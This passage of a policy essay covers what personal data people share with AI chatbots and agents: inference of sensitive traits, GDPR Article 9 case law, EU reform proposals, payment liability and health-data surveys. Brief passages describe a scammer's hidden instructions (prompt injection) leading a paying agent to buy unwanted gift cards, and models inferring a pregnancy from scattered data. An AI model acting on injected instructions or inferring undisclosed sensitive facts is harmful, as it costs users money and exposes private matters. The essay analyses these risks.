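Newer results are mixed. Zaman and Garimella's model was good at inferring users' countries from their ChatGPT messages but poor at inferring gender and older ages. Their test was closer to real use because nobody had selected messages that gave the answer away. Like Staab and colleagues, though, they tested attributes outside Article 9.

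*Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Simon Lermen and colleagues, tested whether language models could link pseudonymous writing to the person behind it. In the most favourable setting, their system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none. This makes it riskier to assume that text is safe once the names have been removed.

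Users are poor at predicting such inferences. In *Beyond PII* (2025), Synthia Wang and colleagues showed 240 Americans short texts and asked what a model could infer from them. The participants did only a little better than chance. When they rewrote the texts to block an inference, they succeeded 28% of the time. They most often paraphrased, which was the least effective method. Making the text vaguer worked better.

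The evidence therefore supports the second premise well for facts such as where someone lives, but less well for the facts that Article 9 protects. Engelmann and Nissenbaum's warning about weak links between data and traits applies here. But a wrong inference can also do harm. An employer who wrongly concludes that an applicant is pregnant may still reject her.

### How the EU's highest court dealt with inference

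The Court of Justice of the EU addressed the third premise in case C-184/20, decided in August 2022. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of this online. The director of an environmental organisation refused to file a declaration. Part of the dispute concerned publishing the name of a person's spouse or partner. Such a name is not in itself special-category data, but the Court held that Article 9 applied because a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it.

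The Court went further in October 2024 in C-21/23, the Lindenapotheke case. The owner of that German pharmacy sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon. A competitor sued, arguing that the owner needed customers' explicit consent to process their orders. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, thought the link to anyone's health was too uncertain, since people also buy medicine for a child or to keep at home. The Court disagreed and held that a customer's name, address and choice of medicine were health data, even if the medicine was only probably for the customer.

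In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court had already ruled that Article 9 applies whether or not the company wants the sensitive information and whether or not it is correct. It added that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. That could matter a lot for an AI with ongoing access to a mailbox, because most mailboxes contain at least one message about somebody's health.

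With these judgments, the Court has made Article 9 a list of facts to protect, whatever data reveal them, so a company can't avoid the rule by collecting a partner's name and leaving the "sexual orientation" field blank. This answers the charge that lists protect little, but it strengthens the other half of Solove's objection, because a great many kinds of data could reveal a listed fact.

The Court hasn't settled whether using data requires explicit consent when the data reveal a sensitive fact only in combination. In both the Lithuanian case and Lindenapotheke, the fact could be inferred from the data in one short step, but a model may combine forty clues that each mean little alone. If the Court required explicit consent whenever such a combination was possible, nearly every online shop would need it, and regulators could enforce the rule against only a few of them. If it required a direct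 link between the data and the fact, inferences from combined clues would be exempt.

### The case for keeping lists

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, defends the categories in *Sensitive Information* (2015). He surveyed dozens of privacy laws and identified four factors that lead lawmakers to call information sensitive: it can cause harm, the harm is likely enough to matter, people usually share the information in confidence, and most people worry about it. On this account, a category is a rough summary of the harm a kind of data tends to do, and harm is also what Solove cares about.

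A summary like this has practical advantages. Under Maryland's ban on selling health data, a company knows in advance what it may not do, and a regulator can check for a sale. Under a rule against uses that create too much risk, someone would have to estimate the risk of each use. That would usually be the company itself, which has an interest in a low figure. Expected harm is also hard to estimate, because nobody has reliable numbers for the chance that a particular AI company will leak a particular kind of data.

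Solove can reply that the categories are unclear in practice. The pharmacist on Amazon evidently didn't think he was processing health data, and the Court's own adviser agreed with him. But many cases are clear. A diagnosis is clearly health data, and a rule that works for diagnoses is worth having even if it is hard to apply to sales of cough syrup.

The argument that a list should match what people expect supports California's list, but counts against Article 9's omission of location and messages. Lists can change, though slowly, and Ohm recommended adding protection for location and some metadata (data about a communication, such as who contacted whom) to the usual categories.

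Some laws already combine the two approaches. Beyond Article 9's list of sensitive data, the GDPR requires companies to assess any processing that is likely to be high-risk. Maryland's definition of health data covers data that a company uses to identify someone's health status, so the category depends partly on use. Listing protected facts and regulating how companies use data that might reveal them would meet most of Solove's objection without making regulators judge every case from scratch.

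### The proposed changes to Article 9

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. An earlier draft would have kept the extra protection only for data that directly reveal a listed fact. IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act* quotes the view that such a change would be "a step back" from the rule in Lindenapotheke. Brandstätter's *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* (2025) reports that the final proposal left the definition of sensitive data unchanged. The Council of European Dentists' *Digital Omnibus on GDPR* (2026) nevertheless warns that inferred facts would lose their protection. The amendments to Article 9 that it quotes don't support this, since they only add exceptions.

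One new exception concerns biometric authentication. The other would cover special-category data that a developer doesn't need but that end up in its AI system or training data. The developer would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model, the developer could leave the data in place but would have to keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

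CED objects that companies can stretch the term "disproportionate effort", because they can always call retraining an expensive model an unreasonable burden. It adds that a model stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so a company can't easily prove that a particular medical fact played no part in an answer. Both points seem right. A filter can stop a model from printing a patient's name beside a diagnosis, but it protects the patient less than deletion would.

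Data-protection authorities were more favourable. The board of national authorities (EDPB) and the EU's own supervisor (EDPS) welcomed the exception's aim in a joint opinion, summarised in their *Digital Omnibus* (2026), but asked for a clearer scope and for safeguards throughout a system's life. Latvia objected, in comments to the Council of the EU, that an exception for one technology undermines a law meant to apply to all technologies.

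Governments then narrowed the text. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, the exception should cover only "incidental and residual" processing, where the developer didn't initially intend to process sensitive data. This probably would not cover a company that trains on its users' chats. Zaman and Hoque found health data, broadly defined, in about a fifth of the ChatGPT conversations they studied. If European users are similar, a company that trains on millions of conversations must expect to process health data, even if it isn't trying to.

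#### Ordinary data in AI training

The Commission also wanted the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. The April note recommended dropping this article, partly because authorities had already confirmed that legitimate interest can apply. The article was back by 21 October, when the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' common position. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the restored article, numbered 88 bis.

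The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it happened "in the context of AI", including the use of chats and posts from decades ago. On Cornelißen's narrower reading, a company must still weigh its interest against the user's, and people keep a right to object. If that weighing still happens in practice, the change is smaller than noyb suggests, but a user can't object if she never learns that a company is training on her data.

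The article would also make it matter more whether a kind of data is listed in Article 9. A company could cite legitimate interest to train on bank records or location histories, but not to gather health records deliberately. The data many people most want to withhold would be less protected.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and it can negotiate with the governments only after that. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the two members leading the work disagree strongly and have more than 1,500 amendments to consider. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants a "real deregulation agenda". An earlier draft report in Parliament would have strengthened privacy protections, according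 to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*.

The governments are divided too. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the common position. Germany had proposed exempting some companies from the GDPR altogether, so it was hardly voting for more privacy.

### What regulators have told companies about AI agents

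Regulators have begun to apply the existing rules to AI agents. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists reports from the EU's supervisor in November 2025 and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in January 2026, and guidance from Spain in February and Turkey in March. These documents do not all carry the same weight, because the ICO says explicitly that its report is not guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes.

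The Spanish guidance is the most detailed on how the GDPR applies to AI agents. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that it matches the law's duties to features of agents such as planning, memory and acting on their own. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* summarises the guidance as advising against both uncritical adoption and outright rejection, and adds that a well-designed agent could improve compliance.

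Much of the difficulty is working out who is responsible. The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process data, and fewer on a processor that works on its behalf. When an agent books a flight, the AI company, the booking tool and the airline may each be a controller or a processor. Iglesias reports in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that the Spanish authority wants these roles analysed case by case and expects the controller to design and document the data flows. The documents would show whether the booking tool receives a passport number for a domestic flight, but the user may never see them.

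The ICO's report lists the unintended use or inference of special-category data as a risk of agents. An agent is more likely than a chatbot to make such inferences because it can read several stores of data that used to be separate. Biometric Update's *UK ICO launches report, unveils plans to foster responsible agentic AI* quotes William Malcolm of the ICO as saying that the public needs assurance that its information is secure "before placing their trust in agentic systems". But security alone wouldn't stop a company that people trust from inferring special-category data about them.

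### A pregnancy that no source mentions

Suppose a woman lets an agent read her calendar, her supermarket orders and her phone's location so it can plan her week. She is eight weeks pregnant and has told nobody. Her calendar shows two appointments marked only "Dr Shah". She has stopped ordering wine and started ordering folic acid and ginger tea. Her phone was in a building for an hour that houses an ultrasound clinic, a dentist and an accountant.

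Retailers have made this kind of inference for years. In 2012, the *New York Times* reported that Target, an American chain, used purchases of about 25 products to estimate whether a shopper was pregnant. An agent that reads three sources has more data for such inferences.

The arithmetic shows how weak clues add up. Suppose that 4% of the women who use the service are pregnant, which makes the odds 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. Suppose also that appointments like hers are 5 times as common among pregnant women as among the rest, the change in groceries 10 times, and the visit to the building 8 times. These figures are invented. If the clues are independent of each other, each one multiplies the odds:

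*odds of pregnancy = 1/24 × 5 × 10 × 8 = 400/24, or about 17 to 1*

| What the agent can read | Estimated chance that she is pregnant |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 4% |
| Calendar only | 17% |
| Location only | 25% |
| Groceries only | 29% |
| Calendar and groceries | 68% |
| All three | 94% |

The 94% is probably too high, because the clues aren't really independent. A woman having fertility treatment or someone who had recently miscarried might produce all three without being pregnant. An agent that suggested a pram would hurt either of them.

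Under the GDPR, if the company's system records that she is probably pregnant, that record is health data, and the company needs her explicit consent or another exception. It is harder to say whether Article 9 applies before anyone draws that conclusion. After Lindenapotheke, the folic acid purchase might count as health data by itself, though many women take folic acid before they conceive and a supermarket isn't a pharmacy. The calendar entries and the location are less clear, and the Court hasn't decided a case in which only the combination reveals the pregnancy.

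When a woman uses an AI service to plan her week, California law treats her precise location as sensitive information, but not her groceries. She can tell the company to stop using sensitive information to infer things about her, provided she knows it is doing so. Maryland law would protect her more, because the company would have to show that it strictly needed her location to plan her week, and it couldn't sell her location or health data.

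She can also protect herself by limiting the data she connects to the agent. She has never told an AI that she is pregnant, but the agent can still work it out. On these figures, withholding her location would lower the estimate from 94% to 68%, and connecting only the calendar would lower it to 17%.

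## Financial data: records, credentials and the power to spend

The supermarket orders that helped give away a pregnancy were also financial records, though few people would call them that. Polls about "financial information" tend to combine four things with different risks:

- records, which show what someone earns, owns and buys
- credentials, such as card numbers and banking passwords
- identity numbers, such as a Social Security number, which a thief can use to borrow in someone else's name
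- authority to spend the user's money

### What people refuse

*US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a November poll of 2,026 US adults by SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details to complete a purchase they had requested. The share was 65% among Boomers and 34% among Millennials.

Discomfort is weaker than refusal, and the question combines a credential with authority to spend, so respondents couldn't say if they would let an agent pay through a digital wallet that hides the card number. SEON also asked what people would share with an agent. Only 15% would share "financial information", but 34% would share their purchase history, which is a financial record. Presumably many people took "financial information" to mean account numbers or balances.

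Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and sells no fraud protection, offers better evidence on people's views about giving AI the authority to act. For its *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), the survey organisation NORC asked 4,073 US adults from a randomly recruited panel how they would feel about an AI agent doing five things without needing approval each time.

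| What the agent would do | Somewhat or very uncomfortable | Very uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Apply for a loan or credit card | 74% | 54% |
| Buy routine products or services | 64% | 39% |
| Buy and sell investments | 62% | 37% |
| Move money between the user's accounts to avoid fees | 57% | 34% |
| Switch to cheaper insurance or credit | 56% | 32% |

People objected least to an agent moving money between their own accounts and switching them to a cheaper deal, and most to it taking on debt. When asked what would make them more comfortable with agents making financial decisions, 45% chose approving each action in advance, 44% chose a full refund for the agent's mistakes, and a quarter said nothing would.

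People also worry about account access when a bank controls the AI. In the same survey, 65% were uncomfortable with a chatbot that could access their account and fix a billing problem. Fewer (38%) objected to an AI that flags possible fraud and freezes accounts if needed. That AI also has to read the records and can act on them, so people seem to judge the purpose as well as the access.

*Everyday Planning and Shopping Lead Consumer Shift to AI Assistants* reports an October survey of 2,113 US adults by PYMNTS, a publisher of payments-industry news and research. About one in five would let an autonomous agent manage finances or banking, and just over 30% would let one handle at least part of their shopping. Nearly half of those who already used AI for many tasks would let an agent manage finances or banking. Consumer Reports found little difference between AI users and others in financial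 situations, but it counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past three months as a user, so that group included many light users.

Vendors' survey results vary widely. Riskified, another fraud-prevention company, found in early 2026 that 55% of 2,000 American and British shoppers weren't comfortable letting an agent complete a purchase, according to Forkast. In another Riskified survey, of more than 5,000 people worldwide, 70% felt at least somewhat comfortable with it, CX Dive reports. The surveys covered different populations, and "somewhat comfortable" is an easy answer to give, so neither figure is a safe estimate of how many people would refuse.

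These polls had no separate questions about passwords or identity numbers. In the academic studies, both are among the data people guard most closely, although only about a sixth of answers to an assistant's financial requests were "never".

### How much thieves take, and how much victims lose

American consumers filed 1,358,253 reports of identity theft with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025, according to Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*. Of these, 597,770 involved credit cards, 210,030 involved loans or leases, and 114,244 involved bank accounts. The credit card figure covers both misuse of existing cards and new cards that thieves opened in a victim's name, so it mixes the harm from a stolen card number with the harm from a stolen Social Security number.

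Complaints also come from a small and unusual share of victims. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics survey for 2021, only 1.3% of victims had contacted the FTC and 7% had told the police. Because the survey used a representative sample, it gives a better picture of a typical case than complaints do.

| Most recent incident | Lost money they hadn't got back | Average loss among those | Average time to resolve | Severely distressed |
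|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of an existing credit card | 9.4% | $460 | 2.6 hours | 5.4% |
| Misuse of an existing bank account | 18.5% | $760 | 4.4 hours | 10.7% |
| New account in the victim's name | 9.2% | $1,900 | 5.3 hours | 17.5% |
| Other fraud with personal information | 8.6% | $1,540 | 4.9 hours | 13.1% |

Thieves took something from 78% of the credit card victims, with an average loss of $620, but fewer than one victim in ten was still out of pocket at the time of the interview. Victims of bank account misuse were about twice as likely to be out of pocket. When a thief opened a new account, the victim was no more likely to be out of pocket than a card victim, but those who were had lost about four times as much.

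*2026 Identity Fraud Study* (Sando, 2026) estimates that new-account fraud affected 5.4 million Americans in 2025 and that they spent an average of 17.8 hours resolving it. The official survey's figure is about 760,000, but it covers only people whose latest incident involved no other type of theft. Fraud may have grown since 2021, but Sando's estimate comes from an online survey of 5,010 people, and the two surveys probably count different things. Javelin, the research firm behind the study, has industry sponsors, though it says they took no part in the analysis.

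#### Damage to credit

A fraudulent loan can hurt victims even if they never repay any of it. In *The costs of financial fraud victimization* (2024), Hamdi, Kalda and Sovich studied credit records from Equifax, a credit bureau that employs one of them. Victims had an average of $28,278 owing on the accounts they disputed as fraudulent, and took an average of three years to report the theft. Compared with similar borrowers, their credit scores fell by more than 10 points and stayed lower for over two years. Lenders rejected them more often, and their bankruptcy filings rose by 64% of the average rate.

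The $28,278 is what thieves borrowed, and victims can often get it removed from their records. The link with bankruptcy is also open to doubt, because Hamdi and colleagues identified victims from people's own reports, and someone who can't repay a genuine loan has a reason to call it fraudulent. A few such people in the data would make identity theft look more ruinous than it is.

In *Financial Consequences of Identity Theft*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Blascak, Cheney and colleagues reached a milder conclusion from similar records. The immediate effects of severe identity theft on credit files were typically small and temporary, and lasting improvements followed, perhaps because victims watched their finances more closely. Both results could be true if most victims recover quickly and a minority suffer badly. Hamdi and colleagues found the worst effects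 among people with low incomes or poor credit, who are least able to cope with a rejected loan application.

#### Fraud that needs no stolen number

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people and businesses reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025. Identity theft accounted for $186 million and card and check fraud for $283 million, together about 2% of the total. Investment fraud, in which criminals mostly persuade victims to send the money themselves, accounted for $8.6 billion.

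These totals leave out many ordinary card thefts, which people report only to their bank. Still, based on these totals, the most expensive failures seem to happen when someone with the power to pay believes a lie. Prompt injection could fool an AI agent with the same power.

Bank logins are also far more valuable to a thief than card numbers. The FBI received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, in which criminals often pose as a bank's support staff to obtain the login. Losses totaled $359.7 million, or roughly $76,500 per complaint. A typical victim surely loses much less, because people are more likely to report large losses to the FBI.

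### Do data breaches cause identity theft?

An AI company's leak would matter less if leaked data rarely led to fraud, but the evidence on that link is mostly correlational so far. In the official survey, identity theft was more than twice as common among people who had received a breach notice as among everyone else. Harrell noted in *Data Breach Notifications and Identity Theft, 2021* (2024) that the survey didn't record whether the notice or the theft came first. People who have just lost money to a thief may also pay more attention to letters about breaches.

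Among people whose email or social media account someone had misused, 23% had received a breach notice, compared with 25% for credit cards and 28% for new accounts. One might expect bigger differences, because a leaked Social Security number helps a thief open a credit account but is little help in breaking into a social media profile. The similar rates suggest that part of the link between breaches and theft comes from something other than the leaked data, such as having many online accounts. Breaches that expose several kinds of data at once could also produce this pattern.

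*Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* tests whether thefts rise after very large breaches. The researchers, at the University of Michigan, combined six waves of the official survey, covering 41,091 victims, and compared the timing of thefts with a database of breaches. They found a statistically significant rise one to two months after very large breaches. However, the survey didn't cover every month, and the researchers filled the gaps by assuming that the number of victims changed at a steady rate between waves. Filled-in months can't show a real jump, so the test depends on fewer observations than the 13-year period implies.

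Other estimates range from a large effect to none. Javelin, whose clients include companies that fight fraud, estimated in 2015 that consumers whose data had been exposed in a breach were three times as likely to suffer fraud (Lemos (2015), *Data Theft Victims Face Three Times Higher Risk of Fraud, Report Finds*). Moore, Turner and Walker, in *Data Flows, Technology, and the Need for National Privacy Legislation*, found no evidence that breaches lead to more harm to consumers. They worked with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and hoped to inform a federal privacy law that would override state laws.

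Better data would be hard to get, because only 21% of victims in the official survey knew how the thief had obtained their information. Those who did know probably noticed something obvious, such as a scam call or a missing wallet. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The 2026 ITRC Trends in Identity Report* (2026) has the same weakness. Among people who asked the centre for help, 36% of compromises came from sharing information in a scam, 27% from access to a device, and 10% from a breach. Victims can easily overlook a breach, since a stolen number may circulate for years before anyone uses it.

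Exposure also changes how people behave. Mikhed and Vogan found that after hackers stole data from South Carolina's tax agency in 2012, some of the people affected began to monitor their credit files or froze them. If these precautions work, a comparison of exposed and unexposed people will understate how dangerous the leak would have been without them. So many companies have lost data that a researcher would also struggle to find a comparison group whose details never leaked.

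### The expected harm from a leaked number

The official figures allow a rough calculation of the harm once a number has leaked. The first step is to estimate how much a leak adds to the yearly chance of misuse. For credit cards, 2.77% of people had a card misused as their latest incident, 25.4% of these victims had a breach notice, and so did 12.2% of all people. That gives:

*with a notice: 2.77% × 25.4 / 12.2 = 5.8%*

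*without a notice: 2.77% × 74.6 / 87.8 = 2.4%*

The difference is 3.4 percentage points. The same method gives 0.42 points for new accounts and 0.84 for other fraud using personal information, the two crimes for which a Social Security number is most useful. The table assumes that breaches explain the whole difference and that an hour of a victim's time is worth $30.

| | Card number | Social Security number: new accounts | Social Security number: other fraud |
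|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of misuse in a year | 3.4% | 0.42% | 0.84% |
| Money not recovered, averaged over all victims | $43 | $175 | $132 |
| Value of time spent | $78 | $159 | $147 |
| Expected harm in a year | about $4 | about $1.40 | about $2.35 |

On these figures, a leaked card number costs its owner about $4, and a leaked Social Security number costs about $3.75 in the first year. But the bank will replace a card within days, while a Social Security number usually lasts for life. If the added risk stayed the same for ten years, the cost of the leaked Social Security number would reach about $37. If each fraudulent new account also did $5,000 of damage through worse credit (an invented amount), the total would be nearly $250. The estimate depends heavily on how often the rare bad cases occur.

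The first-year and ten-year figures can be checked against the Equifax breach of 2017, which exposed the data of about 147 million Americans. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* puts the total cost to victims between $263.8 million and $1.72 billion, or $1.80 to $11.70 per person exposed. That is close to the first-year figure and well below the ten-year one.

Several of these inputs could be badly wrong. Breach notices cover all kinds of data, and many recipients had neither a card number nor a Social Security number exposed, so the true risk after a leak that exposes one may be several times higher. It may also be lower, because breaches probably don't explain the whole difference. The $4 is an average, and most people lose nothing while a few lose a month's rent.

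Whether a refusal makes sense also depends on the chance that the AI company leaks the number, which nobody knows. If that chance were 1% a year, the expected harm would be 4 cents for the card and, over ten years of misuse, 37 cents for the Social Security number. Sharing a Social Security number also adds less risk if thieves already have it from Equifax or elsewhere. Even so, people may lose nothing by refusing, because a chatbot can explain a tax form without knowing whose it is.

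### Who pays for unauthorised payments

Victims of card theft lose little, largely because the law makes banks absorb most of the loss. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, and nothing if the thief had only the number. The big card networks promise to waive even the $50.

The rules for debit cards and electronic bank transfers are less generous. If someone loses a debit card and tells the bank within two business days of noticing, she is liable for at most $50. After that, her liability can reach $500. If she fails to report unauthorised transfers within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows them, she may bear the whole loss from any made after that deadline. She is also without the money while the bank investigates, whereas a disputed credit card charge is the bank's money. These differences may help explain why victims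 of bank account fraud in the official survey more often lost money.

The EU's Payment Services Directive, known as PSD2, generally requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If a card was lost or stolen, the customer bears at most €50 of the loss, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. She must also keep her security credentials safe. A customer who typed her banking password into a chatbot might have to argue about whether that was grossly negligent.

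#### When the user authorised the agent

All these protections depend on the payment being unauthorised, so they may not cover a mistake made by an agent the user has allowed to pay. Suppose a woman tells her agent to book a flight for the 12th, and it buys a non-refundable ticket for the 21st. There was no fraud, and the airline sold exactly what the agent ordered.

Under American credit card law, use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. If a cardholder gave an AI agent permission to use her card, the $50 limit on liability for unauthorised use probably doesn't protect her. The official commentary on the rules for bank transfers is stricter. A customer who gives a family member or co-worker the means to make transfers is fully liable when that person exceeds the authority given, until the customer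 tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

The commentary was written with people such as co-workers in mind, not AI agents. A court could treat the agent as a tool, or the company that runs it as the person she authorised. Either way, the bank has a good argument that it followed her instructions. Most US states also have a law under which software can make a binding contract for its user, even if no human reviewed the purchase. She would have to try to recover her money from the AI company, whose terms of service may limit what it owes.

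Prompt injection makes the question harder, because a scammer's hidden instructions could lead the agent to buy gift cards the woman never wanted. American rules count a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtains the card or login by fraud, but this scammer never had either. The agent made the purchase, and it had permission to pay. The bank might refund her anyway, but she can't count on it.

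In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the way she agreed with her bank, and most online payments require two forms of proof, such as a password and a phone. If she must confirm each payment on her phone, she can catch the wrong date. If she has given the agent a general permission in advance, the bank can cite that as her consent. EU shoppers can usually return online purchases within 14 days, which would cover shoes but not the flight. A replacement for PSD2, on which negotiators reached a deal in November 2025, would make banks refund people tricked by criminals posing as the bank, but it was not designed for mistakes by an agent, such as misreading a date.

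Few people think the user is mainly responsible when an agent's transaction goes wrong. In SEON's poll, 65% of those with an opinion held the company behind the agent responsible for a fraudulent transaction the agent completed, and 14% held themselves responsible. When Consumer Reports asked about any harmful financial decision an agent made without specific approval, only 6% said the consumer should bear the most responsibility. Many users would presumably be surprised by how weak their claim on the bank might be.

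This gives people a reason to care who runs the agent. PYMNTS's *Shoppers Trust Banks Over Retailers to Let AI Buy* reports that just over a quarter of consumers would most trust a purchasing agent from their digital wallet provider. Nearly a fifth would most trust one from a card issuer, and 16% would most trust one from a merchant. A card issuer that ran the agent would find it harder to blame someone else for a mistake, although its terms would still matter.

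### Rules for sharing bank records

No single American law keeps bank records secret. The Bank Secrecy Act, despite its name, makes banks keep records and report suspicious transactions to the government. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial companies to protect customers' data and lets customers opt out of some sharing with outside companies. That law covers what the bank does with the records. If a customer pastes her own statement into a general chatbot, the chatbot company may have no duties under it, though other privacy and consumer laws still apply.

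In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued an open-banking rule that would have made banks share a customer's data with other companies at her request. The rule would have limited those companies to collecting and using what they reasonably needed for the service she asked for, and banned them from selling the data or using it for targeted advertising. Her permission would have expired after a year unless she renewed it.

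Banks sued, and the Bureau decided to reconsider the rule. In August 2025, it asked the public who should count as a customer's "representative" when requesting her data, a question that matters a great deal for AI agents. A federal court blocked enforcement of the rule that October. Without an enforceable rule, what an agent can read and keep depends mainly on contracts between the bank, the AI company and any firm that connects them.

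EU law already limits how companies can use payment account data. Under PSD2, a company that reads people's payment accounts for them must register with a regulator, obtain their explicit consent and use the data only for the service they requested. These limits apply to payment accounts, and a 2023 proposal to extend data sharing to savings, investments and loans was still under negotiation at the end of 2025. An AI company can avoid registering by having a registered firm fetch the data, but then the GDPR governs what the AI company does with them. It may not need explicit consent to use the data, because financial data are not among the special categories listed in Article 9 of the GDPR.

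The European rules let people share records without sharing credentials. A customer approves the connection on her bank's own page, and the agent receives a key that can read transactions but can't change her password. She can withdraw the key later. If she gives the agent her login instead, it can do anything on the site that she can.

### Which of the four refusals the evidence supports

People have the strongest case for refusing to share a banking password. Sharing it puts the whole balance at risk and may weaken the customer's claim to a refund. It's also rarely necessary where a read-only connection is available. The same reasoning applies to letting an agent use a browser already logged in to the bank, which gives the agent much of the same power without revealing the password.

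People have a much weaker case for withholding a credit card number, though it is among the items they guard most closely. The expected loss from sharing one is pennies, or a few dollars if the number leaks. Someone who gains little from sharing may still have reason enough to refuse, to avoid the nuisance of replacing the card. A debit card deserves more caution because a thief would be spending the cardholder's own money.

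Withholding a Social Security number is sensible whenever the task can be done without it. If the task requires it, as filing a tax return does, the risk from one more copy may be worth taking. Americans can also freeze their credit files for free, which stops most lenders from opening accounts in their name. A freeze guards against the main danger even if the number leaked years ago, but it doesn't stop someone from filing a false tax return.

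The evidence supports refusing unsupervised payments by an AI agent more than it supports refusing all agent payments. An agent's mistake may not be covered by the protections that limit a cardholder's losses from theft, and it could lose the user as much as the credit limit or balance the agent can reach. Approving each purchase removes much of that risk, provided that the user reads what she approves. A prepaid card with $100 on it limits the loss even if she doesn't. Half of SEON's respondents were uncomfortable with an agent paying for something they had asked it to buy, but many of them might reasonably accept it with approval or a spending cap. The case for refusing is stronger for bank transfers, because they are often hard to reverse.

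Fraud statistics provide the least support for withholding records. A thief can't take money with only a list of last month's purchases, though he could use it to make a scam more convincing. A 2023 study cited by Hamdi and colleagues found that limits on data sharing and tracking reduced complaints of financial fraud, so sharing ordinary data more widely may carry some risk. Privacy is a better reason to withhold records, because they can reveal a pregnancy, a gambling habit or a separation, and banks don't compensate customers for that exposure. It justifies refusing to connect an account more than refusing to share a single transaction. Someone puzzled by a $40 charge can paste in the merchant's name and the date without sharing the rest of her records.

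## Health data: symptoms, records and mental health

Once an employer learns of a diagnosis, the disclosure can't be reversed the way a bank can refund a fraudulent charge. How serious this is depends on which health data an AI receives. A symptom described in a chat reveals far less than a connected medical record. A smartwatch adds readings such as heart rate and sleep, which its owner may not know how to interpret. People who discuss their mental health often talk about their relationships and their past too.

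### What people will tell a chatbot

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 people in June. It found that 34% of American adults use chatbots for health. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and a fifth to understand lab results. Pew asked adults who use chatbots for health how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with one, and 29% said extremely or very comfortable, 42% somewhat, and 26% not too or not at all.

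The last figure contains few refusals. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that 19% were "not too comfortable" and only 6% "not at all comfortable". The respondents already used chatbots for health, so the figures leave out anyone too uncomfortable to start. The question also covered everything from a cough to a psychiatric history.

Some people use chatbots because they want privacy. Pew found that 18% of adults, or just over half of those who use chatbots for health information, ask them about health topics they are uncomfortable talking about.

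#### Whether the condition matters

*LLMs for health* reports an experiment by Gwenn Beets and colleagues that tested whether people hold back more about sensitive conditions. In September 2025 they surveyed 1,388 Dutch adults from a panel drawn at random from the population register. Each participant imagined having two conditions, either both physical or both psychological, with one more sensitive to discuss than the other.

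In one kind of scenario, the participant had seen a doctor about a condition such as anaemia and then asked a chatbot follow-up questions. In the other, the participant photographed a letter from, say, a psychologist treating them for an eating disorder, and asked the chatbot to summarise it. After each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they intended to use the chatbot and how willing they were to share information such as their medical data.

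Intention to use the chatbot averaged 2.83 for the less sensitive conditions and 2.75 for the more sensitive ones. The difference was statistically significant, but sensitivity accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation. Willingness to share averaged 2.61, a little below the midpoint, and did not vary significantly with the condition's sensitivity or type.

People's views of chatbots mattered far more. On a standardised scale, willingness to share was 0.46 higher for each step up in perceived benefits and 0.18 lower for each step up in perceived risks. People were also more willing if they knew more about AI or already used chatbots for health, and less willing if they had never used a chatbot or usually took their questions to a specialist. Age, gender and general health had no clear effect.

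The experiment may understate how much the condition matters. Participants rated even the "less sensitive" psychological conditions 3.16 out of 5 for sensitivity, against 3.91 for the "more sensitive" ones, a smaller gap than for the physical conditions (2.22 and 3.65). Most participants were also imagining an illness they didn't have, and shame is hard to imagine. The link between perceived benefits and willingness to use chatbots doesn't prove that benefits persuade people, because someone who likes chatbots will probably rate them as useful and be willing to use them.

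Still, each participant judged both a more and a less sensitive condition, so a large difference should have been easy to detect. They seem to have been lukewarm about telling a chatbot anything medical, whatever the illness.

Neither study asked about giving AI ongoing access to medical records or smartwatch data. This became a real choice in January 2026, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and Apple Health data.

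### Extortion with therapy notes

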